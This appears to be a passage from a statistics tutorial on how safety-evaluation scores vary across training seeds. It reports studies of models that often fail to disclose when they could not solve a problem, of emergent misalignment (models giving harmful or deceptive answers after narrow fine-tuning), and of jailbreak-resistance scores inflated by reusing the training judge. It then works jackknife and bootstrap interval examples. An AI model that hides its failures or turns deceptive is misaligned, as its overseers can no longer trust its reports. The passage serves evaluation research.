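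The share of problems solved ranged from 0.340 to 0.490, with a standard deviation of 0.047. The failure disclosure rate ranged from 0.257 to 0.903, with a standard deviation of 0.185. The two were essentially uncorrelated, so a developer could not have used the solve rate to identify the models with low disclosure rates. Ten runs ended with a higher disclosure rate than the starting model, and ten ended with a lower one.

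Evaluation noise explains very little of the variation between runs. Each model failed on roughly 280 of the 480 responses, so its disclosure rate would have a standard error of about 0.03 if the responses were independent. Noise of that size would account for less than 3 percent of the variance between runs. When the researchers sampled new responses from the same 20 models for a later comparison, the standard deviation between runs was 0.189, almost the same as before.

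They had chosen the 20 prompts because the starting model failed on them and admitted it, which might have exaggerated the differences. But the standard deviation was larger on 80 other prompts, at 0.266. The solve rates on the full set of 100 problems, however, varied no more than chance alone would produce, much like the accuracies of Jordan's image classifiers.

The choice of detector mattered more. The main detector searched for phrases such as "unable to find" and "closest", and it missed some admissions that human readers recognized. With the broadest set of detectors, the standard deviation fell from 0.185 to 0.113. Some of the measured spread therefore came from how models worded their admissions, but the models still differed greatly in whether they admitted failure.

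If a developer had trained only five of these models and found the average mean and standard deviation, the t interval for the seed mean would run from 0.40 to 0.86. Using one run per recipe would be even less reliable, because two runs of the same recipe would typically differ by about 0.26, enough to look like a substantial effect of whatever the developer had changed.

### Small causes of large differences

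Feng and colleagues also tested whether these differences could arise without changing the seed. They kept the seed and the order of the training data fixed, and changed only whether the computer split each batch of 32 responses into pieces of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32. In exact arithmetic, all six versions would make the same update to the model, but on real hardware their rounding errors differ slightly. Failure disclosure ranged from 0.186 to 0.848, with a standard deviation of about 0.25, at least as large as the one between seeds. When they repeated one version five times, all five runs matched exactly. Switching from one type of Nvidia processor to another changed disclosure from 0.787 to 0.204.

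Fixing the seed therefore only selects one result, and different hardware may select a very different one.

In a further experiment, the researchers saved the complete state of a run partway through training, including the random number generators, and continued from it ten times with new random choices of response. In the experiment with the widest spread, disclosure after the ten continuations ranged from 0.112 to 0.880. The median standard deviation was 0.10 across eight such experiments, four of which measured the use of a planted phrase instead of disclosure.

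Training one model most of the way and branching it into five saves money, but it can hide how much scores differ between separate runs. From a state saved at step 240 of one run, the ten continuations ended between 0.605 and 0.871. From the same step of another run, they ended between 0.177 and 0.530. A developer who branched only one of the two runs would see a moderate spread around the wrong mean, as happens with fine-tunings that share a checkpoint.

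Short trial runs would understate how much scores vary between retrainings. The standard deviation across the 20 retrainings was 0.061 after 15 steps, 0.139 after 150 and 0.185 after 300. The ranking of the runs at step 150 also poorly predicted their ranking at step 300, with a correlation of 0.14.

### Why some behaviors vary more than others

Feng's team suspected that disclosure varied because the reward didn't depend on it, and tested this with a behavior unrelated to honesty. They taught models to say "Thanks for the question" in some of their answers, with no rule for when to say it. After reinforcement learning, the fraction of answers containing the phrase ranged from 0 to 0.90 across runs. They then trained models to use the phrase when a prompt ended with one marker and omit it when the prompt ended with another. All 20 runs followed this rule perfectly at step 150, and 19 still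 did at step 300.

A penalty for drifting from the starting model also made disclosure more consistent. Feng and colleagues applied it only to responses that were in the right format but wrong, and called the method *anchoring*. In 20 matched pairs of runs, it reduced the standard deviation of disclosure from 0.189 to 0.089. The standard error of the mean would fall by the same factor for a given number of runs, so a developer would need about 4.5 times as many runs without anchoring to get the same standard error.

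Anchored models also solved fewer problems, so some of the reduction in standard deviation might have come from learning less. The researchers checked this with unanchored models from earlier in training, when their average solve rate matched that of the anchored models. These earlier models had a standard deviation of 0.139, so learning less explains only part of the reduction. In a 7-billion-parameter model, anchoring cut the standard deviation from 0.28 to 0.09 and slightly raised the solve rate.

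Anchoring changes the recipe, and with it the seed mean and the amount of seed noise. Neither is a fixed property of a base model or a safety test, as the results for other settings also suggest:

| Setting | Runs | Range of failure disclosure | Standard deviation of disclosure | Standard deviation of solve rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 20 | 0.257–0.903 | 0.185 | 0.047 |
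| Same, from another starting checkpoint | 20 | 0.171–0.895 | 0.220 | 0.063 |
| OLMo-2-1B, Countdown | 20 | 0.072–0.903 | 0.255 | 0.034 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, finding shortest paths | 20 | 0.000–0.986 | 0.349 | 0.044 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Countdown | 19 | 0.000–0.770 | 0.281 | 0.122 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, prompted to report failures | 8 | 0.056–0.628 | 0.238 | 0.106 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, a different learning algorithm (PPO) | 8 | 0.673–0.814 | 0.047 | 0.013 |

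The standard deviation across seeds in the shortest-path result was 0.349, larger than the 0.289 expected if scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1. This suggests that the runs gathered toward the two extremes, with some models nearly always admitting failure and others almost never. Intervals based on a bell curve can have poor coverage for a population like that, for reasons given in a later section.

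Several other models did not show the wide spread. The researchers trained Gemma-2-2B, Phi-4, Llama-3.2-3B and a distilled version of Qwen (one trained to imitate a stronger model) three times each. Phi-4 disclosed its failures at a uniformly high rate, and the distilled Qwen runs gave similar results to one another. But three runs are weak evidence of stability. Even when scores are normally distributed, the standard deviation of three runs is less than half its true value 22 percent of the time. The researchers conclude only that a large spread is not universal, and they do not claim to know how common it is in deployed systems.

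### When two seeds disagree

In *emergent misalignment*, a model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, unexpectedly starts giving harmful or deceptive answers to unrelated questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tested 12 open models for this in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. They fine-tuned each model on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code, using two seeds. A judge model then rated the alignment of three answers to each of 240 prompts on a scale from 0 to 10.

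Two of the 12 models became significantly more misaligned on both seeds. Three others did so on only one:

| Model | Extra misalignment, first seed | Extra misalignment, second seed | Significant on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06 | 4.42 | Both seeds |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 | 1.21 | Both seeds |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 | 2.06 | Second seed |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 | 2.29 | Second seed |
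| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 | 1.00 | Second seed |

A researcher who used only the first seed would have reported emergent misalignment in two of these models, and one who used only the second would have reported it in all five. But the seeds disagree less than these yes/no verdicts suggest, since all ten differences are in the same direction. DeepSeek-V3.1 has the largest gap between seeds, 1.36 points, but counts as consistent because both of its results are far from zero. As with the "acquired" verdict in the grid game, nearly equal results can get opposite verdicts when they are close to the threshold. Llama's difference of 0.99 was not significant, while Qwen3-30B-Base's difference of 1.00 was.

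Two runs are also too few to estimate the average over seeds precisely. For Llama-3.1-70B, the mean difference is 1.5 points, with a 95 percent t interval from −5.3 to 8.3.

Differences in when misalignment appears could add to the disagreement. Schreiber and Goldstein tested checkpoints throughout training and found that misalignment usually appeared late, after the model had learned most of the coding task. In Qwen3-235B, the last checkpoint without significant misalignment was at step 24 for one seed and step 12 for the other. If training had stopped at step 20, only the second run would have passed that point. Seeds that alter when a behavior appears can therefore produce two groups of scores, even if all the runs would eventually behave the same way.

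Ordinary fine-tuning can also produce noticeable differences. In the study of 440 unsafe instructions described earlier, Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on Dolly, a harmless general-purpose dataset. After four passes through the data, its harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across five seeds. Independent chance on each of the 440 prompts would typically produce a range of about 0.05, so retraining probably added to the variation. But this was the most extreme case among about 40 combinations of model, dataset, training length and temperature, and the most extreme of so many would look large even if seed noise were small. Every fine-tuned model was still clearly more harmful than its base model, so the seed did not affect the study's main conclusion.

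### A small spread around a disputed score

Some safety scores change little when a model is retrained. *DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to resist jailbreaks by having it compete against an attacker model that was learning at the same time. The training was run with three seeds, and the resulting models gave harmful responses to 6.8, 6.2 and 7.6 percent of 2,000 adversarial prompts, a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points.

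The reward in this recipe penalized harmful responses directly, so the small spread fits Feng's finding that training makes a behavior consistent when it specifies that behavior clearly. Most of the 0.7-point standard deviation may be evaluation noise, because chance variation on 2,000 prompts, if independent across prompts, could produce a standard deviation of almost 0.6 points. But with only three runs, the data are compatible with a true standard deviation anywhere from 0.4 to 4.4 points if the scores are normally distributed.

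A larger uncertainty came from the judge. All three scores came from Qwen3Guard, a safety classifier that had also supplied the reward during training. When Yu and colleagues rescored the model behind the 6.8 percent figure with two other judges, WildGuard and GPT-4o, the rate of harmful responses was 25.7 percent with each. The t interval from the three seeds, 5.1 to 8.6 percent, reflects only how much Qwen3Guard's scores vary between runs, so it doesn't account for this nearly fourfold difference between judges. The researchers acknowledge that the near-zero rates they first reported on several tests were an artifact of using the same judge for training and scoring.

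The choice of judge can also affect comparisons between methods. Under Qwen3Guard, the original judge, the new method beat an earlier one, MAGIC, by 12.8 points on these prompts, many times the seed noise of either method. Under GPT-4o the scores were 25.7 and 26.2 percent, a difference smaller than the seed noise under Qwen3Guard. Under WildGuard the gap was 21 points. The new method kept its lead in 22 of the 24 attack-success comparisons repeated with the two outside judges, so its overall ranking was much more stable than any single score.

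## Computing a jackknife interval from the runs

Once the developer has a score for every run from the same test and the same judge, a jackknife interval takes only a few lines of arithmetic. It needs no further training or testing. (Researchers also use the jackknife by leaving out training examples and retraining, a different procedure that a later section covers.)

### Leaving out one run at a time

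Let θ̂ be any summary of the K run scores, such as their mean. Let θ̂₍ᵢ₎ be the same summary computed without run i, and let θ̄ be the average of these K leave-one-out values. The jackknife standard error is

SE = √( (K − 1)/K × Σ(θ̂₍ᵢ₎ − θ̄)² ).

For the mean of the five runs, the calculation looks like this:

| Score left out | Mean of the other four | Deviation from 8 | Squared deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
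| 4 | 9.00 | 1.00 | 1.0000 |
| 5 | 8.75 | 0.75 | 0.5625 |
| 6 | 8.50 | 0.50 | 0.2500 |
| 7 | 8.25 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| 18 | 5.50 | −2.50 | 6.2500 |

The squared deviations add up to 8.125. Multiplying by 4/5 gives 6.5, and the square root is 2.55 percentage points.

The jackknife multiplies the sum by (K − 1)/K, whereas an ordinary variance would divide it by K − 1. With five runs, any two of the leave-one-out means share three of their four runs, so they lie much closer together than the means of separate experiments would. The larger factor corrects for this by making the jackknife variance 3.2 times the ordinary variance of the five leave-one-out means.

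### Why the result is the textbook standard error

The answer, 2.55, is the same as s/√K, and this is no accident. Efron and Gong (1983), in *A Leisurely Look at the Bootstrap, the Jackknife, and Cross-Validation*, introduce the jackknife as a way of rewriting the standard error of a mean so that it extends to other summaries. The proof is short. Without run i, the mean is

x̄₍ᵢ₎ = (K x̄ − xᵢ)/(K − 1).

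The average of these values over all K runs is x̄, so the deviation for run i is

x̄₍ᵢ₎ − x̄ = (x̄ − xᵢ)/(K − 1).

Squaring the deviations, adding them up and multiplying by (K − 1)/K gives

Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² / (K(K − 1)) = s²/K.

This holds for any K and any scores, so a developer who reports a jackknife standard error for the mean over seeds is reporting the ordinary standard error. The jackknife adds no information about the shape of the population, and it is no more reliable when there are few runs.

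### Choosing the multiplier

To get an interval, the developer multiplies the standard error by a quantile, then adds the result to the mean and subtracts it from the mean. Because the jackknife standard error is the same as the textbook one, the intervals for the example are still 0.9 to 15.1 percent with the t quantile and 3.0 to 13.0 percent with the normal quantile, 1.96. The description "a 95 percent jackknife interval from five runs" is therefore incomplete unless the developer also states the quantile.

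John Tukey, who named the jackknife, suggested using the t quantile with K − 1 degrees of freedom for any summary. Efron (1979) called this a "rather optimistic assumption" in *Bootstrap Methods*. The supporting theory covered only large samples, where the t and normal quantiles are almost equal, so it gave no reason to prefer either. The mean is an exception because its t interval is exact when the scores are normally distributed.

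### Bias correction and pseudo-values

The jackknife began as a way to reduce bias, the amount by which an estimate is wrong on average. Maurice Quenouille developed the idea in papers of 1949 and 1956, and Tukey adapted it to standard errors in 1958. Yang and Kolassa (2021), in *The Impact of Application of the Jackknife to the Sample Median*, explain Quenouille's reasoning. Suppose the bias of an estimate from K observations is about a/K, for some unknown number a. An estimate from K − 1 observations then has a slightly larger bias, about a/(K − 1). The difference between the two is a/(K(K − 1)), so

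(K − 1) × (θ̄ − θ̂)

estimates the bias, and the developer can subtract it.

Breheny's statistics lecture *The Jackknife* uses a standard example, the variance with K in the denominator instead of K − 1. For the five runs, this is 130/5 = 26. The leave-one-out versions average 24.375, so the estimated bias is 4 × (24.375 − 26) = −6.5. Subtracting this from 26 gives 32.5, which is exactly the usual variance s². For a mean, the estimated bias is always zero.

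Tukey's version of the method uses *pseudo-values*, one for each run:

pᵢ = K θ̂ − (K − 1) θ̂₍ᵢ₎.

The average of the pseudo-values is the bias-corrected estimate, and their standard deviation divided by √K is the jackknife standard error. For a mean, the pseudo-values are the original scores. For instance, leaving out the best run gives 5 × 8 − 4 × 9 = 4, which is that run's score.

For other summaries, Tukey proposed treating the pseudo-values as if they were K independent observations, which is why the interval uses a t quantile. But they are not independent in general, because each one depends on all the runs. They can also look quite unlike the data. The median of the five runs is 6, and without the 18 percent run it is 5.5, so the pseudo-value for that run is 5 × 6 − 4 × 5.5 = 8. The full set of pseudo-values is 4, 4, 6, 8 and 8, so the bad run doesn't stand out.

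### Ratios and other smooth summaries

The jackknife is more useful for summaries that have no simple standard error formula. Suppose the developer also tests the five models with a jailbreak added to every request, and their harmful-response rates rise to 10, 11, 13, 14 and 32 percent. The mean rises from 8 to 16, so the jailbreak doubles the rate. To put an error bar on this ratio, the developer leaves out both scores of one run at a time:

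| Scores left out (plain, jailbreak) | Ratio of the remaining means |
| --- | --- |
| 4, 10 | 1.944 |
| 5, 11 | 1.971 |
| 6, 13 | 1.971 |
| 7, 14 | 2.000 |
| 18, 32 | 2.182 |

The jackknife standard error is 0.17. The ratio is fairly stable because the same model is worst on both tests. Leaving out whole runs preserves this connection because it keeps each run's plain and jailbreak scores paired, which leaving them out separately would not do.

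A ratio of means is a *smooth* summary as long as the mean in the denominator isn't close to zero, meaning that a small change in any run's weight changes the ratio by a nearly proportional amount. Smoothness matters because the jackknife standard error comes from replacing the summary with a linear function that matches it at the leave-one-out points, as Efron and Gong show. With many runs, each has little weight, so the linear function approximates a smooth summary well.

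Five runs are not many. Efron also gives a formula for the variance of a ratio that uses calculus instead of leaving out runs, a version known as the *infinitesimal jackknife*:

(r/K)² × Σ(yᵢ/ȳ − zᵢ/z̄)²,

where r is the ratio, y the jailbreak scores and z the plain ones. It gives a standard error of 0.12 for the same data. Gottlieb, in *Asymptotic Accuracy of the Jackknife Variance Estimator for Certain Smooth Statistics*, proves that the two methods become equivalent in large samples for smooth functions of means. Here the ordinary jackknife gives an answer nearly 50 percent larger, and the theory can't show which is closer to the truth with five runs.

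A developer might also want an error bar for the standard deviation between runs, which is another smooth summary. The standard deviation is 5.70 for all five runs. Leaving out any one of the four good runs raises it to between 6.1 and 6.6, but leaving out the bad run lowers it to 1.3. The jackknife standard error is 4.05, and most of that comes from the bad run.

The jackknife can do well with somewhat more observations. Efron and Gong tested it on samples of 15, using the 25 percent trimmed mean, which discards the highest and lowest quarters of the data before averaging. The jackknife standard error averaged 0.280 for a normal population, where the true value was 0.286, and 0.224 for a skewed population, where the true value was 0.232. Estimates from individual samples were less dependable, with a standard deviation of 30 percent of their average for the normal population and 38 percent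 for the skewed one.

### Why the median fails

A developer who worries that one bad run distorts the mean might report the median instead, but the jackknife doesn't give a valid error bar for the median. Leaving out one run at a time, in order, gives medians of 6.5, 6.5, 6, 5.5 and 5.5, and a jackknife standard error of 0.89.

That number depends only on the middle three scores, 5, 6 and 7. The 18 percent run could have scored 8 or 80 without changing it, which is fine because the median also ignores how bad the worst run is. The problem is that the two small gaps between the middle scores determine the whole width of the error bar. If the middle three runs had all scored 6, the standard error would be zero, as if five runs were enough to determine the seed population's median exactly.

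More runs don't solve this. Statisticians call a variance estimate *consistent* if its ratio to the true variance settles at 1 as the sample grows, and the jackknife variance of the median is inconsistent. A set of course notes, *Jackknife variance estimator for the sample median*, shows why for an even number of observations. Leaving out any score in the lower half makes the upper of the two middle scores the median, and leaving out any score in the upper half does the reverse. The jackknife variance is therefore

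(K − 1)/4 × (gap between the two middle scores)².

The gap shrinks as K grows, but it remains just as variable relative to its size. The ratio of the jackknife variance to the true variance approaches W², where W is a random number from an exponential distribution with mean 1. Efron gives the mean of this limit as 2 and its variance as 20. W² is below 1 about 63 percent of the time, so the jackknife usually understates the variance of the median, but occasionally it overstates it by a large factor. In the notes' simulation with 50 observations, a nominal 95 percent interval had only about 70 percent coverage. With an odd number of runs, the estimate depends on two gaps instead of one, which makes the ratio steadier, but the ratio still does not converge to 1.

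The jackknife's bias correction also fails for the median. Yang and Kolassa found that the estimated bias of a median is always zero for an even number of observations. For an odd number, the estimate averages about twice the true bias if the population's density slopes at the median, so subtracting it replaces the original bias with one of similar size in the opposite direction. This happens because leaving out one observation turns an odd-sized sample into an even-sized one, and the median behaves slightly differently in each.

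### Leaving out several runs

Removing one of K observations changes a sample much less than drawing a new sample would. Efron puts the two changes at sizes proportional to 1/K and 1/√K, respectively. The developer can safely extrapolate from the small changes to the large ones for a smooth summary, but not for a median, because the small changes then show only what happens right beside the middle score.

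The *delete-d jackknife* makes larger changes by leaving out every possible group of d runs. If N is the number of such groups, the variance estimate is

(K − d)/(d × N) × Σ(θ̂ without the group − average of these values)².

According to *A General Theory for Jackknife Variance Estimation*, a fixed d is enough for sufficiently smooth summaries, but d must grow with the sample for less smooth ones. For the median, d must grow faster than √K, and the number of runs left in each subset must grow too. With hundreds of runs, a developer could leave out a third of them at a time, using a random sample of the possible groups.

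Five runs are too few for this. Leaving out two at a time gives a standard error of 0.95 for the median, but that figure still depends on only the middle three scores. Leaving out three gives 2.55, but each subset then contains just two runs. The median of two numbers is their mean, so 2.55 is the standard error of the mean.

### Why the worst run fails

For safety, the worst run may matter more than the average, and a developer might report "18 percent in the worst of five runs" with a jackknife error bar. Leaving out any of the four better runs leaves the maximum at 18, and leaving out the worst lowers it to 7. If g is the gap between the two worst runs, the formula always reduces to

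SE = (K − 1)/K × g,

which here is 4/5 × 11 = 8.8 points. The other three scores have no effect. Had the two worst runs tied at 18 percent, the standard error would have been zero.

With the t quantile, the interval would extend from −6.4 to 42.4 percent. A rate can't be negative, and if the claim is about the worst score that the recipe can produce on this test, values below 18 percent are also impossible because one run has already scored 18. More runs don't help here either, because the error bar always depends on one random gap. For example, if run scores were spread evenly over a range, the ratio of the jackknife variance to the true variance would approach the same erratic W² as for the median of a sample with an even number of runs.

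The share of runs above a fixed limit is easier to handle. One of the five runs exceeds 10 percent. Because the share is a mean of zeros and ones, the jackknife gives the ordinary standard error of a mean, which here is 20 percentage points. This large error correctly reflects how little we can learn about rare failures from five runs. But if all five had scored below 10 percent, the standard error would have been zero, even though a sixth run might well exceed the limit.

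### Is the jackknife variance too large?

People sometimes defend the jackknife as cautious, because its variance estimate tends to be too large on average. The result comes from Efron and Stein (1981), in *The Jackknife Estimate of Variance*. It requires that the observations are independent draws from one distribution, that their order doesn't affect the summary, and that the summary has a finite variance. Separate runs of one recipe meet these conditions for a mean, a median or a maximum of harmful-response rates. Under them, the average value of

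Σ(θ̂₍ᵢ₎ − θ̄)²

is at least as large as the true variance of the summary computed from *K − 1* runs. *Iterated Jackknives and Two-Sided Variance Inequalities* (2019) extends bounds of this kind to independent observations that need not share a distribution, and to summaries that depend on their order.

But the developer wants the variance for K runs, and the factor (K − 1)/K adjusts for this by assuming that variance is proportional to one over the number of runs. This is exactly right for a mean, whose jackknife variance is correct on average. *Extrapolation Techniques in U-statistic Variance Estimation* (Wang, 2015) shows that the adjustment adds to the upward bias for many other summaries, including the sample variance. Efron and Stein's inequality does not cover the adjustment, so the guarantee does not extend to every summary at the full sample size.

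Even when jackknife estimates are too high on average, the estimate from a single experiment can easily be too low. Wang simulated 500 samples of ten observations from each of several populations and used the jackknife to estimate how variable the sample variance was. The estimates averaged 31 percent too high for a population with two separate peaks and 3 percent too high for a normal population. In the normal case, the standard deviation of the estimates was larger than their average, so many of them must have been far too low.

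Even for a mean, where the variance estimate is unbiased, the standard error is slightly too small on average, because taking a square root pulls large values down more than small ones. With five normally distributed scores, the estimate averages 94 percent of the true standard error. Using the t quantile instead of 1.96 accounts for this when the scores are normal.

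## Computing bootstrap intervals from the runs

The bootstrap draws new samples of K runs from the observed scores, whereas the jackknife leaves runs out. *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (Hesterberg, 2014) presents the bootstrap as an extension of the *plug-in principle*, the ordinary statistical practice of using an estimate where a formula needs an unknown quantity. The textbook standard error uses s in place of the unknown standard deviation, and the bootstrap extends this by using the observed scores in place of the whole unknown distribution.

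### Redrawing five runs

To make one resample, the developer picks one of the five runs at random, writes down its score, puts it back, and repeats until there are five scores. One resample might be 4, 7, 7, 18 and 5, with a mean of 8.2.

Most software draws thousands of random resamples. With five runs there is no need, because a computer can list all 5⁵ = 3,125 ordered resamples in an instant. Order doesn't affect the mean, and ignoring it leaves only 126 distinct resamples. (For K runs, the counts are K to the power K and the binomial coefficient "2K − 1 choose K".) The 126 resamples have just 49 different means, and these fall into clumps according to how many copies of the bad run they contain:

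| Copies of the 18 percent run | Ordered resamples | Share | Range of means |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1,024 | 32.8% | 4.0 to 7.0 |
| 1 | 1,280 | 41.0% | 6.8 to 9.2 |
| 2 | 640 | 20.5% | 9.6 to 11.4 |
| 3 | 160 | 5.1% | 12.4 to 13.6 |
| 4 | 20 | 0.6% | 15.2 to 15.8 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.03% | 18.0 |

The upper tail therefore describes one training run, counted three or more times.

*Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026), which used 10,000 bootstrap resamples throughout, points out that this number controls only how precisely the computer finds the percentiles. A caption such as "95% CI, 10,000 bootstrap resamples" can therefore make the evidence sound stronger than it is. Hesterberg recommends 10,000 resamples for routine work and about 15,000 where accuracy matters, so that two people with the same data get nearly the same answer. Listing every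 possible resample removes this disagreement. In the example, the exact 97.5th percentile of the means is 13.2, but 10,000 random resamples would give 13.0 more than a quarter of the time.

### Percentile and basic intervals

The *percentile interval* runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the resampled means, which here is 4.8 to 13.2 percent. Of the 3,125 means, 56 are below this interval and 51 are above it. Both counts are less than 2.5 percent of the total, which is about 78.

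Why should the middle of the resampled means say anything about the seed mean? The resampled means scatter around 8, the observed mean, and not around the unknown seed mean. The argument has to go through the *errors*. Suppose the error of a resampled mean, x̄* − x̄, has about the same distribution as the error of the real one, x̄ − μ, where μ is the seed mean. In the example, 95 percent of resampled means lie between 3.2 points below the observed mean and 5.2 points above it. If the observed mean has the same relation to the seed mean, then

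−3.2 ≤ 8 − μ ≤ 5.2,

and rearranging gives 2.8 ≤ μ ≤ 11.2. This is the *basic interval*, which the lecture notes *The Bootstrap* call the pivotal interval. In general it runs from 2x̄ − q(97.5%) to 2x̄ − q(2.5%), where q is a percentile of the resampled means. It is the percentile interval reflected about the observed mean.

Totty, Molyneux and Fuentes (2021) explain in *The Importance of Discussing Assumptions when Teaching Bootstrapping* that the percentile interval follows from the same argument if we also assume that the errors are symmetric around zero. Reflection then leaves the interval unchanged, so the two intervals agree. Here they differ by 2 points at each end, so the resampled means are not distributed symmetrically.

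The basic interval needs fewer assumptions than the percentile interval, but it can contain impossible values. If the five scores had been 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10 percent, the percentile interval would be 0 to 6 and the basic interval −2 to 4. The basic interval also extends further in the wrong direction when the population has a long upper tail. If the recipe occasionally produces a very harmful model and the developer's five runs happen to miss it, the mean will be too low and the scores will look more consistent than they should. An interval that allows for this has to extend far above the mean. The percentile interval extends further up than down, although not far enough, while the basic interval extends further down than up. Hesterberg works out a case with moderate skewness, where a correct 90 percent interval would extend 1.13 standard errors down and 2.75 up. The percentile interval extends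 1.43 down and 1.81 up, and the basic interval 1.81 down and 1.43 up.

The basic bootstrap interval assumes that the spread of the sample mean doesn't depend on the seed mean. This assumption fails for harmful-response rates near zero, because a recipe with a higher average rate usually varies more across seeds.

### BCa: correcting for bias and skewness

The *BCa interval* (bias-corrected and accelerated) also uses percentiles of the resampled means, but it chooses different ones. For a desired tail probability with normal quantile z, which is −1.96 or 1.96 for a 95 percent interval, it uses the percentile

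Φ( z₀ + (z₀ + z)/(1 − a(z₀ + z)) ),

where Φ converts a normal quantile into a probability. If z₀ and a are both zero, this gives the ordinary 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.

The bias correction z₀ is the normal quantile of the share of resampled means below the observed mean. If exactly half are below, z₀ is zero. The acceleration a measures how quickly the standard error changes as the true value changes, and software usually estimates it from the jackknife. For a mean, the formula is

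a = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)³ / ( 6 × (Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²)^1.5 ).

The cubed deviations in the example are −64, −27, −8, −1 and 1,000, which add up to 900. The squared deviations add up to 130, so a = 900/(6 × 1,482) = 0.10. The bad run accounts for nearly all of this value.

Finding z₀ should be easier, but 220 of the 3,125 resamples have a mean of exactly 8, and the developer has to decide whether those count as "below":

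| How to count ties | Share below 8 | z₀ | Percentiles used | BCa interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not at all | 49.7% | −0.01 | 5.0th and 99.2th | 5.0 to 13.6 |
| Half of them | 53.2% | 0.08 | 6.7th and 99.6th | 5.0 to 15.4 |

The programming convention for handling ties, which few users know about, moves the upper end of the interval by 1.8 points. With only five runs, the correction uses a percentile so far out that only 21 resamples lie above 13.6, and no resampled mean falls between 13.6 and 15.2. With hundreds of runs, ties would be a tiny share of the resamples and the two versions would agree.

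BCa raises both ends of the percentile interval, which is the right direction for a population with a long upper tail. But the data contain only one bad run, which is very weak evidence about how often bad runs happen or how bad they get. Hesterberg notes that in small samples BCa, like the percentile interval, doesn't adjust for the narrowness of the resampled distribution or for the uncertainty in the standard error, which the t interval does allow for.

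### The bootstrap-t interval

The t interval takes its multiplier from a table that assumes normal scores. The *bootstrap-t interval*, or studentized interval, builds its own table from the data. For each resample, the developer computes the *studentized ratio*

t* = (x̄* − x̄) / (s*/√K),

where x̄* and s* are the mean and standard deviation of that resample. The interval then runs from

x̄ − t*(97.5%) × SE to x̄ − t*(2.5%) × SE,

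with SE the ordinary standard error, 2.55. As in the basic interval, the upper percentile sets the lower end.

Dividing the error by the standard error gives a ratio whose distribution depends less on the unknown population, which in theory makes the method more accurate when K is large. According to Hesterberg, its one-sided coverage errors shrink in proportion to 1/K, while those of the t, percentile and basic intervals shrink in proportion to 1/√K.

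For the five runs, the 2.5th percentile of t* is −9.49 and the 97.5th is 1.76. The interval is 3.5 to 32.2 percent, and its upper end is far above the worst observed score.

The large negative ratio comes from the 1,024 resamples that leave out the bad run. These resamples have means well below 8, and some have almost no spread, so the formula divides a moderate error by a tiny standard error. For example, the resample 4, 4, 4, 4, 5 has a ratio of −19. The upper end of the interval therefore depends mainly on how close together the good runs are. If they had scored 4.75, 5.25, 5.75 and 6.25 instead of 4, 5, 6 and 7, the mean would still be 8 and the standard error would barely change, but the upper end would rise from 32 to 52 percent. Totty and colleagues repeat a warning from the bootstrap literature that outliers can strongly influence this interval.

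Five of the 3,125 resamples contain a single run drawn five times. Each has a standard deviation of zero, so its ratio is infinite. This doesn't affect the interval here, because these resamples are only 0.16 percent of the total. With three runs, though, 3 of the 27 resamples have no spread. If the three scores are all different, the resample made entirely of the lowest score has a ratio of minus infinity, and the one made entirely of the highest has a ratio of plus infinity. Each is 3.7 percent of the resamples, more than the 2.5 percent in each tail, so both percentiles are infinite and the interval contains every number. A program that discards these resamples will print a finite interval without warning the user.

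All of the following intervals come from the same five scores:

| Method | 95 percent interval for the seed mean |
| --- | --- |
| t interval | 0.9 to 15.1 |
| Percentile | 4.8 to 13.2 |
| Basic | 2.8 to 11.2 |
| BCa | 5.0 to 13.6, or 5.0 to 15.4 |
| Bootstrap-t | 3.5 to 32.2 |

A developer who wanted a reassuring result could choose the basic interval and correctly call it a 95 percent bootstrap interval. The upper end ranges from 11 to 32 percent depending on the method, so a reader learns very little from the word "bootstrap" alone.

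### With three runs, the percentile interval is the range

Published work often uses three training runs. With three runs, the 95 percent percentile interval for the mean always extends from the lowest score to the highest. To prove this, call the scores a ≤ b ≤ c.

1. There are 3³ = 27 equally likely ordered resamples.
2. No resample can have a mean below a, and the resample (a, a, a) has a mean of exactly a. At least 1/27 of the resampled means, or 3.7 percent, therefore equal a. This is more than 2.5 percent, so the 2.5th percentile is a.
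3. By the same argument, at least 3.7 percent of the means equal c. At most 96.3 percent are below c, so the 97.5th percentile is c.

The middle score has no effect on the interval. With three runs and 10,000 random resamples, the interval is still practically certain to be the range, since about 370 resamples should consist entirely of the lowest score and about 370 entirely of the highest, and only 250 of each are needed. The result doesn't extend to four runs, where a resample made entirely of the lowest score has probability 1/256, or 0.4 percent, which is below the required 2.5 percent.

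For the three jailbreak-resistant models described earlier, the percentile interval runs from the best score, 6.2 percent, to the worst, 7.6 percent, while the t interval runs from 5.1 to 8.6 percent. It would be reasonable to report 6.2 and 7.6 percent as the lowest and highest scores, but calling them a 95 percent confidence interval after 10,000 resamples makes a claim about coverage that the calculation does not support.

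### When every run gets the same score

If all the runs score the same, every resample is identical, and the percentile and basic intervals have zero width, as does the t interval. BCa and the bootstrap-t require dividing zero by zero. Identical scores are most likely when the result is best, because a well-trained model may give no harmful responses on the whole test.

In *DANGERLENS*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained models of three sizes to refuse harmful requests, some directly and some after earlier training on harmful examples, with three runs per size. They tested each model once on 320 harmful requests. For the middle-sized model with earlier harmful training, all three runs complied with none of the requests, and the paper's table lists the result as 0.000 ± 0.000. A bootstrap over those runs would give an interval from 0 to 0. Yet if each model had an independent 0.2 percent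 chance of complying with each request, all three would still comply with none about 15 percent of the time.

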